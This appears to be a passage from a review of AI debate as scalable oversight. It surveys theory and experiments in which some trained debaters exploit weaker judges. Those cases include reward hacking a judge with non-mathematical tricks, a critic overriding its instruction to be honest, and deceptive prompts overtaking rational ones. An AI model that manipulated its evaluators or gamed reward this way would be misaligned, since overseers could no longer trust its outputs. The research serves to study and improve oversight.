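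Irving and colleagues tried a simple version of debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image, identified 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. Accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent if the liar didn't have to name a digit at the start. Committing to an answer evidently makes lying much harder, because the liar can't adapt the lie to what the opponent reveals.

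That experiment had no consultancy condition, but *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a blog post, reports adding one. When the judge could no longer learn, consultancy got worse as the agent became more capable and debate stayed about the same, as in the table above. Yet debate hardly did better than combining the judge's verdicts on several random sets of pixels. The post concludes that the opponent mostly kept the agent from exploiting the judge, and that the mechanism in the complexity proofs was probably not at work. When the judge was trained too, debate and consultancy were about equally effective.

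### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob could expose Alice's false count because he knew the right count for every range. Suppose instead that she presents a 1,000-step argument for a false conclusion. One step is wrong, but neither of them knows which. If Bob has to point to a step, he will almost certainly pick a sound one and lose. Alice only needed to know that the flaw would be hard to find. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it is a counterexample to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

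Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then disputes one estimate as too high or too low, and the procedure repeats on that smaller claim.

The estimator can therefore doubt the argument without finding the flaw. Bob might say that each of the 1,000 steps is 99.9 per cent likely to be right. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is only 37 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, any step she chooses to dispute will be sound about 999 times in 1,000, as Bob predicted.

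The same arithmetic can hurt an honest prover. If each step is 99.99 per cent certain, the whole argument is 90 per cent likely to be sound. The difference between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent is too small for most people to judge, but it determines whether the conclusion is probably true. The protocol's guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore holds only if her argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion.

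Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate proposal makes arguments stable by giving each smaller claim several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. The post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* explains that the vote adds little if those pieces share a hidden source. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge can't check whether the evidence is independent, and they list this as an open problem. The post's author doesn't work on debate and says no specialist has checked the analysis, but the dependence on independent evidence comes from the original paper.

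An honest debater therefore needs both a true conclusion and an argument for it that can tolerate small errors. For some true conclusions, nobody may be able to find such an argument.

### Judges with predictable blind spots

In the prime number example, suppose the judge thinks 91 is prime, as many people would at first glance, but is right about every other number up to 128. Alice can now claim 32 primes, one too many, and win because the judge will accept 91 as the extra one. Bob can lead the judge to this error, but pointing to it won't by itself show her that 91 isn't prime. He could add that 7 × 13 is 91, which would probably convince her. On questions where no such proof exists, he may have no further argument to offer.

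Average accuracy is the wrong measure of a judge if one side can choose where the dispute ends, even when the judge is right 127 times out of 128. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's cognitive blind spots. Random mistakes are less dangerous, because a debater can't rely on a mistake that might not happen. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists several sources of systematic error, including unusual prior beliefs, limited attention and moral blind spots.

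Irving and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2018. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to convince the judge otherwise, because his argument may start from premises that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. The researchers suggested choosing better judges, training them, giving them different instructions, finding out which questions they can't judge, or taking a majority vote of several judges.

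Voudouris develops that last idea as debate-by-jury. If one juror thinks 91 is prime, another thinks 57 is and another thinks 119 is, a majority will be right about all three numbers, but if every juror thinks 91 is prime, the jury will be unanimously wrong. Even a shared tendency to err can make a majority less accurate than a single juror. If a question is misleading enough that each juror, judging independently, has a 40 per cent chance of getting it right, the majority of a five-person jury will be right 32 per cent of the time, and the majority of a 25-person jury only 15 per cent.

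*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much a jury reduces random error. For K jurors who are each wrong with probability ε, and whose mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the jury's error is proportional to

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

If the jurors' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), five jurors reduce the variance to a fifth of a single juror's. If ρ is 0.5, five jurors reduce it only to three fifths, and no jury, however large, can reduce it below half, which two independent jurors would achieve. Adding jurors therefore helps much less than finding jurors who make different mistakes. Such jurors are hard to find when nobody knows what mistakes each juror makes, and jurors drawn from one culture or trained on similar data will probably share many of them.

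*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* looks for remedies in the structure of the debate, such as when to consult the human judge and whether to allow counterarguments. For example, a designer could ask the judge about the same point in two ways and compare the answers. This helps only if the judge's bias affects one question and not the other.

Many questions also don't end in a step as clear as checking whether a number is prime. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming. Experts may still disagree after the debaters have broken this question into parts. Breaking it up still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is not yet known whether this is true of AI safety research.

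### How much of the debate must a person read?

A proof that a judge can settle a hard question is of little use if the judge must read a million pages to do so. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to be sure of the right answer.

Their method is cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step he says is wrong. If there are about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means, because 2²⁰ is about a million. She then reads three more bits, the step's two inputs and its result, and checks whether the result follows from the inputs. Alice's computation can be as long as necessary because the judge reads almost none of it.

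Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that essentially everything debate can settle efficiently needs only a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. For a question a million bits long, the minimum is about 20 queries if every bit matters, though the paper gives that figure for any problem of this length, however hard. The theorem allows a constant multiple of the minimum, so a harder problem might take 40 or 60 queries, which is still very few.

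These efficiency gains assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They are also measured in bits, but a person can't judge whether an argument is fair by looking up a single bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how efficiency changes when the judge must supply human values. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies a model of this kind, in which both the debaters and the judge can consult human judgement, and the aim is to do so as little as possible. Efficiency also worsens the blind-spot problem, because when a verdict depends on one inspected step and the judge is wrong about that step, nothing else in the debate will correct her.

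*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. According to an online summary, debate needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that training explores enough strategies. Without such guarantees, a debater might never find the honest reply that would beat a lie, and the dishonest debater would keep winning. Even with all three, the safety case covers only situations where a single mistake does little harm.

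### Where debate departs from ordinary argument

Under Mercier and Sperber's theory, argument should work best when people disagree, can answer each other, and share an interest in the right answer. Debate meets the first two conditions by design, at least when researchers assign the sides, but not the third, because each debater gains only by winning.

Nina could give up her answer of 10 cents once Omar had shown her the mistake. If she were a debater assigned to defend that answer, she would have to keep looking for reasons to support it. She would still examine Omar's arguments closely, but only to find objections, and one that merely seemed valid would help her as much as one that was. Debate therefore keeps the one-sided search for reasons but stops the debaters from changing their minds when they hear a better argument, which leaves the judge alone to supply the epistemic vigilance.

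A contest between two persuaders might favour the truth because people evolved vigilance for dealing with speakers whose interests differ from theirs. Unlike Nina, the judge also hasn't defended an answer, so she has no side to protect unless she arrived with an opinion. But she may have no stake in the question, as the students who faced a compulsory exam did, and so less reason to judge the arguments carefully. Researchers can pay judges for being right, but only on questions whose answers the researchers already know, and debate is meant for questions they can't yet answer.

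The theory also requires someone who can explain the right answer in a way that addresses the listener's own mistake. A judge who only reads a debate can't state her doubts, so the honest debater has to guess them. Letting the judge ask questions, as she can in consultancy, would make debate more like a conversation, but a dishonest debater would also learn from her questions where she is confused.

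Finally, listeners have to be free to act on their judgement. A judge who decides alone has no boss to please or party to offend. But paying people to judge every debate would be expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the judges' decisions and using its predictions to decide most debates. Debaters would then mostly be persuading the model, and human vigilance would constrain them only to the extent that the model had learned to imitate it.

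## Does training models to win debates amplify persuasion or tame it?

Training by debate takes thousands of verdicts, so researchers who try it usually use a language model as the judge. They often choose one weaker than the debaters, to stand in for a person overseeing a more capable system. The debaters may then learn to give better answers or to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### What each answer predicts

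If debate training amplifies persuasion, debaters win more often but the judge's accuracy stays the same or falls. Models may also carry the habit of persuading into ordinary use, where no opponent replies. If debate training tames persuasion, the judge becomes more accurate as the debaters improve, because training helps the side with the true answer more than the side with the false one.

Win rates alone can't show whether training amplifies persuasion or tames it. The simple model of debate from the previous section illustrates why. In that model, E is the truth's advantage from the evidence, and Rt and Rf are the rhetorical strengths of the true and false sides. Let E be 1, and let Rt and Rf both be 0 before training. The table compares three possible effects of training. The win rate is for a trained model that debates the untrained one and argues each side half the time. Judge accuracy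 is for a trained model that debates a copy of itself.

| Effect of training | Win rate against the untrained model | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% |
| Rt rises by 2, Rf by 1 | 73% | 88% |
| Both rise by 1.5 | 77% | 73% |
| Rt rises by 1, Rf by 2 | 81% | 50% |

The model that wins most often leaves the judge unable to tell which side is true. The true side was already winning most debates, so a model gains more wins by getting better at defending falsehoods than by getting better at defending the truth.

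Judge accuracy can also mislead when debaters choose their own answers, because verdicts can become more accurate while the answers become less accurate, or the reverse. If a developer keeps the answers and discards the debates, the accuracy of the answers matters more than that of the verdicts.

### The first experiments

Early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the setup. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can show the judge verified quotations, but the judge can't read the rest. In the consultancy control, a single adviser defends the right answer half the time, so a judge who guesses scores 50 per cent.

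In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive without training them, by having each one write several arguments and keeping the most persuasive. Judges identified the true answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael changed the model's weights. They adapted direct preference optimisation to multi-turn debates and had the model debate itself. Training improved the judge's accuracy, which they compared with the model's win rate against versions of itself from other points in training.

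Both results look like taming, since a judge who hears two equally skilled debaters becomes more accurate only if the true side has gained more than the false one. But the hidden story probably helped, because a debater can become more persuasive by finding better quotations, and the story usually contains more of those for the true answer. Such a debater raises E, so the results may not hold for questions where the judge already has all the evidence and needs help with the reasoning.

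The researchers also assigned the answer the model had to defend, which was false half the time, so the results can't show whether training would lead it to choose the true one.

### Better solutions and worse verdicts

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, let the model choose its own answer. As the proposer, the model solves a competition mathematics problem. It then attacks the solution as the critic, and a judge decides whether the solution is right. In a longer version, the proposer replies to the critic, and the critic has the last word.

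Wells and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to debate before a weaker judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each training step used 512 debates, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250. They compared debate with two controls. In the first, their version of consultancy, the proposer chose its own answer and only had to satisfy the judge, which makes it a form of approval training. In the second, a program rewarded the proposer for matching the known answer.

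The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weaker judge, both versions of debate finished between the two controls, as Wells and colleagues had expected. When the Qwen model also served as judge, the methods were hard to tell apart. That judge was nearly perfect at the start, so a critic had little to add.

In the longer version with the weaker judge, however, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge began to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to argue against every solution, and the judge accepted its criticism. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

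Solutions improved even while the judge was rejecting so many good ones because the training compared eight attempts at the same problem and reinforced those that scored above their average. If, for example, the judge accepts 20 per cent of correct solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but they are still twice as likely to be accepted as wrong ones, so training still favours correct solutions.

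Training for approval stops rewarding accuracy once convincing mistakes get nearly as much approval as right answers. A harsh critic lowers approval for both, but the proposer can keep learning as long as some difference in approval remains. If the critic got every solution rejected, the proposer would learn nothing.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which reward the critic only when the judge rejects the solution and let the critic speak last. They suggest penalising the critic if the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at once. They don't know whether such changes would make debate reliable or replace this failure with subtler ones.

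The researchers call their results signs of life, and caution is reasonable because the figures come from a single random seed. They also spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for consultancy, which could account for some of debate's advantage.

### Debate against approval from the same judge

A model is reward hacking when it earns more reward by exploiting errors in the scoring, without doing the task better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic reduces this. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is approval training with a model as the rater.

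They trained a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on math problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. Anthropic (2023) described a design that would also train the judge, on questions with known answers.

In the control, Alice solved a problem and the judge voted eight times on whether her answer was right. She earned the share of votes in her favour, so six votes earned her 0.75. In debate, Bob criticised her solution before the judge voted, and he earned the remaining share, which would be 0.25 in this example. Alice and Bob were the same model with different instructions. A third model, trained on the known answers, gave a rough upper limit.

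| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after hearing Bob | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The difference is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent.

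The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. Alice's accuracy stayed near its best with Bob, but with the judge alone it fell while her reward kept rising. On a task with no answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy then falls is hard to use safely.

To follow the judge's decline, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

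(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. In a set of 100 answers, for example, 70 might be right.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Coefficient |
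|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 72% | 0.61 |
| Late in training | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 96% | 0.20 |

In this example, Alice's approval rises by 24 points, although she solves no more problems than before. The coefficient falls because the judge now accepts nearly everything. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily with the judge alone and stayed stable for much longer with Bob.

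The transcripts help explain this. Without Bob, Alice learned non-mathematical ways to influence the judge. One of them appeared in about 90 per cent of her answers when training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although its weights hadn't changed. In Mercier and Sperber's terms, Alice had learned to lower the judge's epistemic vigilance. With Bob in the debate, she didn't develop these habits, though she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

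### The critic's side of the bargain

Bob's behaviour looks much more like amplification. Kenton and colleagues instructed Bob either to put truth before winning and confirm correct solutions, or to make the best case against Alice. After training, both versions of Bob attacked Alice in the same way and rarely conceded, so the reward had overridden the instruction to be honest.

Bob also exploited the judge. In early trials with no limit on the length of his criticism, he soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these trials. The successful runs limited him to 50, 100 or 150 words, though he still occasionally dominated at 150. The drawback of the limit is that a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

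Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly don't mind if Bob lies. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they would keep only Alice's first answer when deploying the model. One-sided criticism is useful to them if it makes Alice more careful. But they do mind that many of Bob's arguments were silly appeals to the judge, because these took up words he could have used to point out real mistakes.

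A further experiment suggests that Bob relies on such appeals because he has trouble convincing the judge, even though he can often tell whether Alice is right. Kenton and colleagues rewarded him for correctly classifying Alice's solutions, and he learned to do it reasonably well. They then rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and he learned only slowly, perhaps because the judge changed its votes too rarely or voted too randomly for him to learn from. Trouche and colleagues found a similar limit in people, most of whom kept a wrong answer after reading a sound argument against it.

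Letting Alice reply to Bob partly made up for a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting it to 50 words. Bob then bluffed a good deal, and the judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and Alice's accuracy on new problems was nearly as high as with the standard judge and no reply. Her replies also became more rhetorical, so the extra round improved the verdicts but didn't make either debater more honest.

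They also told Alice to give wrong answers on purpose. Her accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the usual level, and she eventually ignored the instruction. Solving the problem correctly was evidently an easier way to win than defending a mistake, as Irving and colleagues would predict. However, her accuracy also recovered without Bob, so the reward for honesty didn't depend on having an opponent. It is also easier to correct a model that was told to lie than one that has learned to.

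Both mathematics experiments show that debate can improve a model's answers while making the critic more manipulative. The judge got worse in one experiment and held steady in the other. Kenton and colleagues think their problems were a fairer test, because the Qwen model in the earlier experiment had already mastered most of its problems and most of the criticism. Their limit on how much Bob could write may matter as much, since without it their critic also came to dominate the debate.

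### Does the critic need to learn?

If training makes critics manipulative, a developer might prefer a critic that is never trained. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) tests this without training any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution, and sometimes 20 replies to each criticism. With the replies, that makes about 52,500 pieces of text and costs roughly $500 per question.

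The researchers then calculated what would happen if a debater wrote n attempts and submitted the one the judge liked best. An attempt that ranks r-th from the bottom among N has the probability

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

of being chosen. With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2 per cent chance if the debater makes one attempt and an 18 per cent chance if it makes ten. By varying n separately for each role, the researchers could put pressure on the proposer and leave the critic alone.

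On programming problems, selecting solutions to convince the judge, with no critic involved, raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, a small-scale case of reward hacking. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging criticisms made almost no further difference on these problems, or on the visual puzzles and formal proofs the researchers tested. On the proofs, letting the proposer reply lowered its accuracy.

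The critic's benefit could have come from the extra text alone, so Arcadia Alignment also let the proposer think for longer without a critic. Debate still did better on programming problems and puzzles, but longer thinking helped more on proofs.

This result favours the simple explanation that a judge does better after hearing an objection, even from an untrained critic. But Kenton and colleagues report that in early trials, debate with an untrained critic did no better than the judge alone, or worse. The amount of optimisation pressure on the proposer may explain the difference. A proposer trained for a long time can learn what an unchanging critic tends to miss, whereas selecting among 50 solutions to one question gives it no chance to learn from other questions. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't capture such learning and that its main experiments covered only 28 questions.

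Getting both sides to learn is also harder than the theory suggests. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) in the prover-estimator version of debate. They conclude that the models exploited the estimator or settled into uninformative strategies. Their measurements support a simpler explanation, that neither side learned much. The prover hardly changed from the starting model, and the estimator's probabilities improved little. The experiment therefore can't show whether training amplifies persuasion.

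### Persuasion or truth as the goal

In the experiments so far, the control differed from debate in several ways, such as how much text the judge read. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, tried to change only the goal. Citing Mercier and Sperber, they argue that a debater who has to convince a sceptic must produce reasons, while one rewarded for the right answer can memorise it.

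Their method, DebateQD, improves the instructions a model receives and leaves its weights alone. It works as follows.

1. The researchers write 35 short instructions, five in each of seven families. The rational family includes "You use logical deduction to win debates" and the deceptive family includes "You lie". One family is deliberately inept.

2. The instructions compete in debates about QuALITY stories that the judge can't read. In each match, both sides argue for the right answer and for the wrong one, and each speaks first and second.

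3. Each instruction receives an Elo rating, the system that chess players use. An instruction rated D points above its opponent has a 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)) chance of winning.

4. Within each family, the lower half drops out, and a language model writes variations on the survivors. In the inept family, the better half drops out.

5. After 20 generations, the researchers test the 15 highest-rated instructions on new questions.

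Under the persuasion goal, an instruction's rating rose when the debater using it won, whichever answer that debater defended. Under the truth goal, the researchers rated pairs of instructions by how often the judge reached the right answer, so a debater defending the wrong answer raised its pair's rating by losing.

Reedi and colleagues compared how much accuracy dropped from the training questions to new ones under persuasion and truth goals, using three sizes of a Qwen model and four sizes of question set. The drop was smaller under the persuasion goal in 10 of the 12 conditions, by up to 13.94% (which seems to mean percentage points). In one of the exceptions, a 32-billion-parameter model with 100 questions, the drop was 1.61 points smaller under the truth goal. Accuracy on new questions was often at least as high under the persuasion goal.

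Accuracy on new questions is a better measure of performance than the gap between training and new questions, and by that measure the claim for persuasion is more modest. Suppose the truth goal produces 90 per cent accuracy on the training questions and 75 per cent on new ones, while the persuasion goal produces 77 and 75. Persuasion's gap is 13 points smaller, but the judge learns the truth about a new story equally often under both.

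Many of the question sets were also tiny. The smallest had three training questions and three test questions, so each test question was worth 33 points. All 15 final instructions were tested on the same few questions, and the paper's confidence intervals appear to account for differences among instructions but not for an unlucky choice of questions. The advantage was clearest with the smallest model and, with the largest model, on the small question sets.

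Kenton and colleagues observed something similar in their own training, but their explanation gives persuasion less credit. A model that learned from the judge kept more of its reward on new problems than a model that learned from the known answers. They suggest that a judge makes the same sorts of mistake on every problem, so a trick that works on the judge transfers easily, whereas mathematical skill varies from one problem to the next. They measured reward and Reedi and colleagues measured accuracy, so this can't fully explain the DebateQD result, but it shows that bad habits can also generalise well.

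The two conditions also differ in more than their goal. The instructions competed when the goal was persuasion but cooperated in pairs when it was truth, which makes it harder to tell which member of a successful pair deserved the credit. Reedi and colleagues could separate the effect of the goal from that of competition by keeping the competition but counting only wins by the side with the right answer. They might find that competition helps and persuasion adds nothing.

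As evidence of taming, Reedi and colleagues report that instructions with higher ratings also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.892 in one run. The correlation includes the inept family, whose starting instructions include "You use incoherent arguments". A judge will learn little from two incoherent debaters, and neither would beat a coherent one, so this family alone could produce much of the correlation. Calculating the correlation among only the serious instructions would better test whether the best persuaders inform the judge best.

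The evolved instructions rated about 132 points higher on average than instructions that a model wrote from examples without any competition. By the Elo formula, that gap means the evolved instructions would win about 68 per cent of the time. The competition therefore made the instructions more persuasive, but this comparison doesn't show whether it made them more truthful.

In the example run that Reedi and colleagues show, the rational family led for most of the 20 generations, but the deceptive family overtook it in the last two. The run stopped there, so nobody knows whether the deceptive family would have kept its lead. Deception might take longer to learn, in which case short experiments would understate how much debate encourages it. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone, because it can encourage deception, and propose combining it with a reward for truth.

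### After the debate is over

DebateQD can't show whether debate habits spread to ordinary use, because its models go back to normal without the debate instructions. When training changes a model's weights, by contrast, those changes remain after the debate ends.

No published study seems to have measured how a model trained to win debates behaves outside them. Wells and colleagues leave measuring honesty to later work, and Kenton and colleagues do the same for sycophancy, persuasion and deception. The closest evidence is the accuracy of Alice's first answers on new problems. But Alice was told beforehand that an opponent would examine her work and that she had to convince a judge, which few users would tell a chatbot.

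There is reason to expect some of the habits a model learns in debate training to spread to other tasks. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on truthful arguments about harmless topics, and afterwards it tried more often to persuade users of conspiracy theories. Kenton and colleagues also cite research in which models that had learned to hack their rewards began to misbehave in other ways. Brown-Cohen and Kenton regard preventing this as the main safety benefit of debate. If a model never learns that manipulating the judge is rewarded, it has no such habit to carry into other tasks.

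That argument applies to Alice but not to Bob. A developer who keeps only Alice's answers still keeps Bob's training, because the same weights were trained for both roles. The model may have learned to use Bob's tactics only when instructed to act as a critic, which would leave its ordinary answers unaffected. But users often ask a chatbot to check their work, which is close to what Bob did. If Nina had worked out that the ball costs 5 cents and asked such a model to check, it might invent an objection and talk her out of the right answer. Training Alice and Bob as separate models would let the developer discard Bob, though Kenton and colleagues note that this would take twice as much memory.

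## How good must the judge be?

Debaters try to win whether or not they were trained to, so persuasion favors true answers only if the judge is easier to persuade of them than of false ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that this matters for training because a weaker system that can judge a stronger one accurately could give feedback that improves the stronger one.

The judge in the simple model of debate had no opinion beforehand and always responded to the evidence. To describe other judges, let B be how far a judge leans towards the true answer before the debate (negative if she leans towards the false one), and let s be how well she follows evidence. She picks the true answer with probability

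1 ÷ (1 + e^−(B + sE + Rt − Rf)).

The table assumes equally skilled debaters and an E of 1.

| Judge | B | s | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no opinion | 0 | 1 | 50% | 73% |
| Has no opinion and can't follow the evidence | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Believes the false answer | −1.5 | 1 | 18% | 38% |
| Mostly knows the answer | 2 | 1 | 88% | 95% |

The debate multiplied both judges' odds of being right by 2.7. The judge who believed the false answer became 20 percentage points more likely to be right, though she is still usually wrong, while the judge who mostly knew the answer gained only 7 points because she had little left to learn. A researcher comparing how well two judges weigh arguments therefore has to know what each believed at the start.

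### Judges who haven't read the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used judges with almost no opinion about the right answers. The questions, from the QuALITY dataset, were about long stories that the judges couldn't read. In some sessions the debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team, and in others they were copies of GPT-4. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

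| Debaters | Judge accuracy, debate | Judge accuracy, consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

Only the difference between the two human conditions was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Human consultants who argued for the false answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was so unconvincing when it argued for the false answer that judges were right more often (87 per cent) than when it argued for the true one (74 per cent).

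Judges therefore reached better verdicts in debate and worse ones in consultancy when the persuaders were more skilful, as the simple model predicts. But this compares people with only one language model, from 2023, whose honesty training may have made it a poor liar. Michael and colleagues also added the conditions at different times, and the group of participants changed.

They scored each judge by

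log₂(probability given to the true answer) − 0.05 × number of times she continued.

A judge who said 50 per cent and stopped at once would score −1. Judges beat that only in human debate, where they averaged −0.89. In the other conditions they averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, although they were right at least 74 per cent of the time. Confident mistakes can cause this. A judge who is always 95 per cent sure, is right 80 per cent of the time and continues four times would score −1.12.

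The researchers also looked for the causes of wrong verdicts in human debates. In 46 per cent of these debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38 per cent the judge missed a clear argument, and in 25 per cent she stopped after one round. A more patient judge would presumably have avoided some of these mistakes.

Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate, because the researchers make the consultant lie half the time. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people chatted with an unreliable model that nobody had told to mislead them. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without help. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without being better than an ordinary conversation with a fallible assistant.

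### Judges who can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used models as judges and added problems in mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when they randomly assigned the answer the consultant had to argue for. But according to Carro and colleagues, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters. In those cases, debate's advantage over consultancy may come mostly from consultants misleading the judge when they argue for a wrong answer.

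In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal dropped the requirement that a debater lie. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. In debate, a second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was right.

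They measured verdicts by macro-F1, because accuracy flatters a judge who accepts everything. If 80 of 100 solutions are right, such a judge is 80 per cent accurate. For each class of solution, right or wrong,

F1 = 2 × correctly placed in the class ÷ (2 × correctly placed in it + wrongly placed in it + wrongly left out of it).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. The judge who accepts everything scores 0.89 on the right ones and 0 on the wrong ones, so her macro-F1 is 0.44.

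The last two columns of the table show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
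| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the unaided judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues say these judges treated the critic's disagreement as testimony rather than a claim to check. Mercier and Sperber make a similar distinction between believing a speaker and evaluating an argument.

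Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The first gain in the table also fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

Debate helped largely by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the judge accepted them 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy. One objection was enough, since the judge gave the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time without the later speeches. Mercier and Sperber expect arguments to improve through replies, but a judge that can test a program itself may not need a reply once someone has pointed out the bug.

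### Judges with strong opinions

Many important questions have no neutral judges. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each participant judged several factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. They judged each claim before and after three rounds of conversation with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant.

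| | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical judges | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Debate left mainstream judges 15 points more accurate than consultancy did. Among sceptics the gap was under 5 points and could have been chance.

The two groups started with nearly the same accuracy, so their general opinions about COVID-19 had little effect on whether they got these claims right. For example, someone who trusts masks can still be wrong about cloth ones. The study is therefore better evidence about people with strong views on a subject than about people who are firmly wrong on the specific question.

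Rahman and colleagues write that judges often resisted a consultant who disagreed with them, but by their own figures the judge switched in about 133 of the 223 sessions in which the consultant argued against the judge's first answer. Consultants with the true answer persuaded 75 per cent of the judges who had been wrong, while those with a false answer persuaded 51 per cent of the judges who had been right. These judges could tell truth from falsehood to some extent, but consultants on either side persuaded them too easily.

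### People judging Claude

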